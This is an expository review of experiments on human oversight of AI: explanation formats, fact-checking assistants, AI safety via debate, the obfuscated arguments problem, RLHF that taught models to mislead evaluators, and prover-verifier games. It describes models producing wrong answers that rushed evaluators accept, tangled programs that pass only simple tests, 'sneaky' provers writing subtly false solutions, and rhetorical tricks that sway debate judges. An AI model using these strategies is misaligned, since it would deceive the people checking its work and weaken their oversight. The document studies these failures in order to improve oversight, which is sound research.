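*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. The analysis covers 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they studied a table of grades and background data, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which data had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

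In the later rounds, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention test. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8 percent of cases.

The 87 percent figure overstates the neglect. The researchers had put the instruction in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the correct answer, which the AI also gave, so they had little reason to read on. The scores also show no sign that fast participants were careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the difficult students.

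Time spent depended mainly on three things:

- When the AI agreed with a person's first choice, she spent about half as long on the suggestion and its explanation as when it disagreed.
- People who had taken longer over their own first choice also took longer over the AI's suggestion.
- Compared with no explanation, highlights took 1.9 times as long, bar charts 3.2 times and text 4.0 times. Much of this is probably just the time it takes to read a paragraph.

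Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject made no reliable difference to the time.

The effect of agreement fits the cost-benefit account, because a disagreement means somebody has made a mistake. But if the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement reassures her, and she is least likely to read the explanation that might have exposed it.

Reading for longer didn't reliably help people judge the AI either. When the AI contradicted participants' first choice, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. People with no experience of AI who saw the text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 percent) as when it was right (76.7 percent). People with AI experience did better with the same text, switching 51.1 percent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 percent when it was wrong. These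 patterns need a fresh test because Spillner and colleagues found them by exploring small subgroups of their data after the fact.

People's accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent with the AI's help. The AI got 11 of 15 cases right, or 73 percent, so people would have done about as well by copying it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar result across many experiments, with people working with AI doing worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

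### Explanations that people can compare with the evidence

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a recent exception, a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which eighty people each answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer with an explanation from a language model got 72.5 percent right, better than the AI itself. Those who saw explanations by human experts got 55.5 percent right, and those who saw only the answer got 48.5 percent. This suggests that people can use some LSAT explanations, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that they were too complicated. However, each group had only about 20 people, and no group worked without AI.

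The same researchers also gave 100 people abstract visual puzzles in which they chose the shape that completes a pattern. People who read a language model's explanation caught 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, while people who saw the model's estimated probability of being right caught 37.5 percent. The differences in error-catching across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The researchers called the result a "Persuasion Paradox" in an earlier draft, but they dropped the phrase in the revised paper and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

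SmarterArticles offers a plausible reason for the contrast. Someone who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check the passage directly, but someone who reads a verbal account of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes, much as the maze participants had to trace written directions. The comparison can't prove this, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and explanations.

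An explanation can also be useful without being easy to understand. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide on eight loan applications. Explanations that listed the influential inputs did not improve accuracy. Counterfactuals did, although participants found them less understandable. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort.

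The best evidence from real work concerns prose explanations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which was screening entries to a global health competition. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, judged 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw such recommendations with written reasons.

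The paper has changed since then. In the version presented in 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, screeners given AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, with or without written reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a newer version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The written reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both accounts, screeners followed the AI more often when it gave written reasons, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. Both accounts measure quality against a panel's judgement, though, and the panel may have been wrong about an unusual idea.

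The 2024 version also separated criteria that screeners could quantify from those that depended on personal judgement. When the AI gave written reasons, people followed it 12 percentage points more often on matters of judgement, but there was no significant difference on quantifiable criteria. Mouse tracking showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's quantifiable grounds for rejection overruled it more, especially when they had written reasons. Those who engaged more with its subjective grounds agreed with it more, although this pattern was stronger without written reasons. People who already doubted a recommendation may have looked at it for longer, so we can't conclude from the tracking data that reading caused them to overrule it. But the pattern on quantifiable criteria is what we would expect from the maze experiments, since a screener can check a claim about a number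 against the proposal.

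## Helping fact-checkers with evidence, verdicts and debate

Like the screeners at MIT Solve, fact-checkers can compare what an AI tells them with something outside it, in their case published sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) used fact-checking to test how much of an AI's work a person should see. Raters did best when they saw the AI's sources but not its conclusions.

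### The sentences, the raters and the assistant

The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements [phosphorus and nitrogen] act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

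The raters in the experiments were online workers whom the team had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They judged one sentence at a time and could search the web themselves. Some also had an assistant, which the team had built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, by training it on fact-checks written by people. For each sentence, the assistant:

1. split the sentence into separate factual claims,
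2. searched the web for each claim,
3. picked out relevant quotations, which a program compared word for word with the search results,
4. explained whether the quotations supported each claim, and
5. gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The team ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They used the verdict that most of the remaining runs reached, and took the share of those runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence.

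### Dividing the work by confidence

The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7 percent of the time. Unaided raters were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. If people had re-judged every sentence and overruled the assistant whenever they disagreed, the results would have been worse.

People did better than the assistant only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the assistant was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a division of work in which the assistant's verdict stands when its confidence is above 62 percent and people decide the rest. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent.

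The percentages translate into roughly these numbers of errors:

| | AI decides everything | People decide the 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 280 doubtful sentences | 111 | 80 |
| Errors on the other 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 236 | 205 |

This division of work prevents about 30 errors and spares people 85 percent of the work. But most of the remaining errors are in cases where the assistant was confident, which nobody checks. The method also needs an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, as this one's did fairly well. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences it used to report the result.

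### What raters did with each kind of help

Next, the team tested whether the assistant could help people rate those 280 sentences, although it rated them less accurately than people did alone. Ten separate groups, each with about 72 raters, saw different parts of its output. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings for the main groups. "No reliable change" means the difference from unaided raters could easily be due to chance.

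| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| All of these plus confidence | No reliable change | 84 | Reliably lower |
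| Verdict and confidence | No reliable change | Reliably higher | Reliably lower |
| Verdict alone | No reliable change | Reliably higher | No reliable change |
| Debate | 64.9 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

(The figure of 45 percent follows from the other two in its row and the assistant's 60.5 percent accuracy.)

Showing raters a verdict with reasons helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw one accepted about 55 percent of the wrong verdicts, while unaided raters made the same mistakes 38.5 percent of the time. On average, the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out.

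This over-reliance persisted even though the interface warned raters in several places that the output could be misleading. In a repeat of the experiment, the team offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80 percent right, but when the assistant was wrong, people shown a verdict with reasons still did reliably worse than unaided raters. Higher pay had helped in the maze experiments, where it is easy to see when a path crosses a wall, but a rater who doubts a well-argued verdict on a sentence has to redo the research.

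Search results with quotations were the only help that reliably raised accuracy overall, and they did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant's quotations may have been sound even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the quotations had to draw the conclusion themselves. Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered, because raw search results took raters longer than any other kind of help and didn't make them more accurate.

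In the debate group, raters saw two full write-ups from the assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They did about as well as people with no help, whether the sentence was accurate or not, and may have ignored both write-ups. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue for an assigned side. Neither write-up responded to the other, so this was a weak test of debate.

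Quotations stopped helping once raters had practice. The team first reported that majority votes by raters with quotations brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3 percent, up from 89.3 percent with unaided raters. But the round with quotations was open to people who had taken part before, whereas the unaided ratings came from the first round. In a later round with experienced raters in every group, unaided individuals scored 74.1 percent on the doubtful sentences, and quotations made no reliable difference. Dividing the work then gave 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with quotations. This fairer comparison suggests that quotations mostly help beginners. Showing experienced raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent.

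### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), using GPT-3.5, the older model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Eighty online workers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The model read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained in a short paragraph why the claim was true or false. It was right 78 percent of the time. The table shows how often the workers were right.

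| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanation and passages | 87 | 43 |
| One explanation for each side | 73 | 56 |

Across all claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanations scored 74 percent and people who read passages scored 73 percent. Those with explanations took one minute per claim, while those with passages took two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who guessed.

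Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably keep people from accepting wrong explanations. Ten passages of 188 words each would take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but people spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they can't have read everything closely. Readers who did reject a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models presumably make such obvious mistakes less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues.

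The last row of the table shows the results for a simple form of debate, in which people saw one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This removed much of the over-reliance, but people also benefited less from ChatGPT when it was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and put him fifth when arguing against it. A reader with only the two explanations could not tell which number was true. In about 42 percent of the reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, people had relied on which side seemed stronger.

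### Why explanations did no harm in a newer study

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For every claim, they saw an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents.

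People accepted 39.5 percent of wrong verdicts when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32.1 percent when shown an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5 percent when shown neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to the evidence make it easier to notice when the AI has misread something. Some participants reported catching errors this way.

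The quotations can't be the whole reason, though, because the DeepMind assistant also cited word-for-word quotations, and its verdicts with reasons still misled people. Warren and colleagues could not test the idea directly, because they had no group that saw explanations that weren't based on the evidence. Several other features of the design could explain the result.

The most important difference is probably the comparison group. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's conclusions with people who had no AI at all. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw a verdict. If verdicts mislead people, they misled the comparison group too, so the experiment could detect only further harm from the explanation. All three groups accepted about a third of the wrong verdicts, which doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

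Participants could also express doubt easily, by choosing "more research" without having to do the research or work out the right answer. In pilot sessions that asked whether claims were true or false, people read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues instead had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. People chose more research for about 27 percent of the AI's correct verdicts too, and in a real office each of those would take up somebody's time.

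Half of the AI's certainty scores were below 50 percent. People used its prediction 46.5 percent of the time when its certainty was low, compared with 62.6 percent when it was high.

Finally, the evidence was short and close at hand. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies followed only 10 to 28 percent of the links to outside pages. But only 55 to 57 percent of participants with explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent of those without, so for some people the explanation replaced the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but it might if the explanations quoted selectively from longer documents.

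A cleaner test would give all participants the same claims and documents, show the verdict to only half the participants, and ask everyone whether each claim is true. Until someone runs that test, the safer interpretation is that accessible evidence helps and that showing a verdict, with or without an explanation, carries some risk of over-reliance.

### Debate as a way to spare the judge

People who saw two opposing write-ups had to weigh both, which is more work than reading one. Debate was originally meant to make judging easier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to judge answers that they could neither work out nor fully check. Two AI systems take turns defending different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty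 the best strategy.

The judge's limited capacity matters because each system can direct her attention. When one side makes a claim, the other attacks its weakest part. The first side must then defend that part in more detail, and the other attacks again, until the dispute is about something small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose a benefits officer has to use 400 lines of bank statements to decide whether a family earned more than $20,000 last year. System A puts the family's income at $20,600, and system B puts it at $19,600.

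1. A divides its total into $11,200 for January to June and $9,400 for July to December. B accepts the first figure and disputes the second, which it puts at $8,400.
2. A divides the $9,400 into $4,500 for July to September and $4,900 for October to December. B disputes only the $4,900.
3. A gives $1,300 for October, $1,300 for November and $2,300 for December. B disputes December.
4. A lists two deposits in December, $1,300 in wages and $1,000 from another account. B replies that the $1,000 came from the family's own savings.

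The officer looks up one line of the statement, which reads "transfer from savings". The money was not income, so B wins. She has added up a few subtotals and read one line out of 400.

The officer can leave the other lines unread because B had an incentive to dispute any errors in them. If A had also inflated the figure for March, B could have won by disputing that instead. If B had dishonestly disputed a correct figure, A could have pointed the officer to a line that proved B wrong. This method fails if both systems miss the same mistake or cooperate to hide it.

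The savings grow with the size of the problem. If every claim rests on two smaller ones for 20 levels, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) claims at the bottom, but a debate follows a single path of 20 steps to one of them. Irving and colleagues describe the savings using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can check one written proof in a reasonable time can settle the problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. It includes problems such as whether a player can force a win in certain board games, where a full proof would need an answer to every possible reply.

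The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake about the final step. The 2018 paper had no trials with human judges. In its one experiment, the judge was a simple program that tried to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 percent of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

### Trials with human judges

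Parrish and colleagues (2022) ran two of the first trials with people and found that one or two rounds of argument did not help participants answer hard questions about a text.

Longer debates helped judges more. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges who had not read the story that the questions were about. The debaters were people who had read it and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

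In both experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and a genuine quotation from it gave the judge concrete evidence, much like the bank statement in the example. It is less clear that debate helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters and lacks only the skill to interpret it.

A consultant who is wrong half of the time is also a weak baseline, because a real assistant usually tries to give the right answer and often succeeds. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no published method of this kind had yet done better than letting people question a good current model. The methods in its own two experiments on helping human judges didn't either.

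Two newer studies tested debate on people who might already hold the wrong view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge statements about little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life". They arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3 to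 48.8 percent.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6 percent was not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the group had 92 people, too few to establish that difference. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance. The study gives reasonable evidence that debate can move people away from a false belief, but weaker evidence that they end up believing the truth.

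Pooling judgements improved accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by vote, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion within groups did not improve accuracy, with 63.0 percent of individual answers right before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. An organisation that wants to use debate may make better use of people's time by asking several of them separately than by holding a meeting.

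Debate also depends on the judge responding to the substance of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading an AI debate about it. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to frame everything after it. The researchers assigned these devices equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

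Some of this shift may come from how the researchers built the debates. They rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, as a debate opponent is meant to. They also kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, and the longer speeches added an argument as well as words. Still, training a debater to win would push it to exploit such weaknesses, and 8.6 points is enough to reward it for doing so.

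### Arguments too tangled to expose

The benefits officer reached the right answer because B could find the faulty line. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Beth Barnes on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a case in which the honest side can't do this. This is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose A defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong, but every step looks plausible and neither system can identify the wrong one. B may have good evidence that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has worked out the answer another way. But the rules of debate require B to name a faulty step, and if it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If it picks a sound step, the judge checks that step and awards the debate to A.

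Telling the judge to distrust long arguments doesn't help, because some true conclusions need them. B could then defeat an honest opponent just by saying that so many steps must contain a mistake. To the judge, this would look the same as a case where the long argument really was flawed. A can exploit this without special insight, because it only has to produce a long, plausible argument, while B has to solve a problem that may be too hard for any computer.

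One reply is to reduce the work the honest side must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest side use an exponential number of steps, which can double with each small increase in the size of the problem. They designed rules under which the honest side can always win in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. This helps when an honest system could write out a sound argument of reasonable length. It does not solve the harder case, in which B has good reason to doubt the conclusion but no such argument to offer.

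The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, no longer has to say which of them is false. It gives a probability for each, and the prover has to challenge an estimate that it thinks is wrong. In the example, B could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

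0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so B can maintain that the conclusion is probably false without finding the flaw. A doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it has no good way to show that any particular estimate is too low.

However, an honest prover with 1,000 sound steps could end up with the same 37 percent. To win, it would have to convince the judge that 99.9 percent should have been 100, a distinction too fine for a person to make. The guarantee therefore holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such tiny differences, and it is unclear how many of the arguments overseers care about are like that. The new rules are also harder for the judge, who must decide whether a probability is too high or too low instead of whether a line in a bank statement says "savings". None of the human trials described above used these rules.

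## Training models to write solutions people can check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots, has no opponent who can expose a false argument, as a debate does. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards those answers too.

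### Rewarding what a rushed reader accepts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder for people to catch, using two small models with about seven billion parameters each.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

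The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One imitated people's ratings of arguments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Task and reward | All judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
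|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column shows over-reliance, which rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before, but people approved more of them. After the model was trained on task ratings, evaluators of its reading answers did worse than chance. Evaluators had not become careless, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

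In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them when training a model to write programs, Wen and colleagues gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, even if it failed the other thirty or so. Training therefore favoured programs that worked on simple inputs, whether or not they worked on difficult ones.

The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions. In one case, evaluators quickly found the fault in the original model's tidy program, which passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent but was hard to follow, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument.

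As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by directly rewarding correct answers. The models answered correctly more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the problem was what the original training rewarded.

### How much the set-up contributed

The reading results are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the originals and judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge an argument only by how plausible it sounded. Under these conditions, training could make a model more persuasive but not more accurate.

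Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance.

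A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage fairly imitates a person who has no time to read it. The second argument has some merit, because overseers do approve summaries of documents they haven't opened. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts.

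Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human trials, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. Their critique casts doubt on whether competent developers would produce such models by accident. The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code also cut about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from only ten evaluators, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = .049). Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strong that incentive is in ordinary training remains an open question.

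### A game between a prover and a verifier

The obvious remedy is to reward answers for being correct and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a much weaker one, the verifier, scores them. Ideally, the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to get it accepted (soundness). Unlike the judge in a debate, the verifier sees only one solution at a time.

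Training runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, some right and some wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles, on a separate set of problems. An instruction tells it to be either helpful, which means writing correct solutions that score well, or sneaky, which means writing incorrect solutions that score well.
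4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round. Both models go back to their original state, so only the data carry over.

In symbols, x is a problem, z is a solution and V(x, z) is the verifier's score, which can be any number. For a right solution z₊ and a wrong solution z₋ to the same problem, the verifier's training aims to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

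log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))

Here σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number t into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is highest when the right solution scores far above the wrong one. A small penalty on large scores keeps all scores centred on zero.

The prover's reward R for a solution is

R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and R = −1 otherwise

where

- c is +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not,
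- h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role, and
- V′ is V(x, z) minus the average score of all the solutions that the prover has just written for that problem in that role.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes this problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3. How old is Shawna's father? Shawna is 9, so her father is 45.

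Suppose the prover writes four solutions. The scores below are invented and average 0.5. The last two columns show what each solution would earn in each role.

| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with every step stated | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 36, with every step stated but 5 × 9 worked out wrongly | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 14, from adding 5 instead of multiplying | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
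| 45, at the end of a rambling text | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, only the clear and correct solution gets a positive reward. The rambling one loses a point even though its answer is right, which pushes the prover towards text the verifier can follow. In the sneaky role, the clear solution with the multiplication error scores highest.

The sneaky prover actually gave the answer 36 in its first round. Solutions like it were then added to the verifier's training data, labelled as wrong, so the same trick no longer worked in the next round. By the third round, the sneaky prover was writing that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, but the first 5 should be a 3, and a reader can find that error only by going back to the question.

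The helpful solutions also changed. Before the game, the model wrote that Shawna was 3² = 9 years old, which is the right number, but it gave no reason for squaring Aliya's age. By the fifth round, it worked out each person's age in turn, stating the relationship from the question and then showing the multiplication.

Training ended once the sneaky prover could no longer find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore understates what prover-verifier games do when it describes them as aiming for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

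### What people could check in 45 seconds

To find out whether people could follow the solutions too, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether each whole solution was valid. The contractors had up to 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from three sources: the model before the game, the helpful prover after each round, and a model trained only to get the right answer. In total, the contractors made 15,983 judgements.

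Training for correctness alone made the model much better at arithmetic but made its solutions much harder to judge. It began to solve each question in several ways, one after another, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors checking the solutions became slower and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy dropped most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer is most needed.

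With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved considerably more problems. The game therefore preserved the original model's legibility as the prover improved, but did not increase it.

The comparison may make the game look somewhat better than it is. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

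There is much less evidence on sneaky solutions. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors judged them with a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, and practice could have hidden some of it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the decline is real, the same training that improved the verifier's ability to catch subtle errors also produced errors that people were more likely to miss. That would not be surprising, since the contractors, unlike the verifier, had not been retrained on the sneaky prover's solutions.

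The main test therefore shows that people could judge a cooperative model's unintended mistakes. It did not test whether they could catch a model that was trying to convince them that a wrong solution was correct.

### A small model in place of a hurried reader

The method assumes that a small model and a hurried person have trouble with the same things. There is some reason to expect this, because neither can easily solve the problem alone and so both depend on the written steps. If a solution skips a step or combines three operations in one line, the reader has to work out what is missing. A solution written so that a weak model doesn't have to do this should also save a person some of that work. A small model is also cheap to run, while paying people to rate every solution in a long training run would be too expensive.

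Kirchner and colleagues were nonetheless surprised that legibility carried over to people, and their other results suggest that it doesn't always. In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for a high score, whether or not its answer was correct. Over several rounds, the verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence because it comes from the same flawed pilot, but it fits the idea that a verifier may improve in ways that don't help a human reader.

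A verifier can also learn to recognise style instead of correctness. In the early rounds, helpful and sneaky solutions looked so different that a very small model could tell them apart from surface features. A verifier that relies on those features will score well in training without checking any arithmetic. The difference faded in later rounds under the reward described above, but it persisted under another reward, and training went badly.

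The size of the verifier also matters. The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, the prover padded its solutions with talk of "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and one solution gave the age of Shawna's father as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. Nobody knows what model size corresponds to a benefits officer with two minutes per case, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

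The verifier also has none of a person's limits on reading time and attention. This difference is hard to see in school arithmetic because the solutions are short. With longer work, a verifier might reward a thorough 20-page argument that a person would never finish reading.

### Paying for legibility with correct answers
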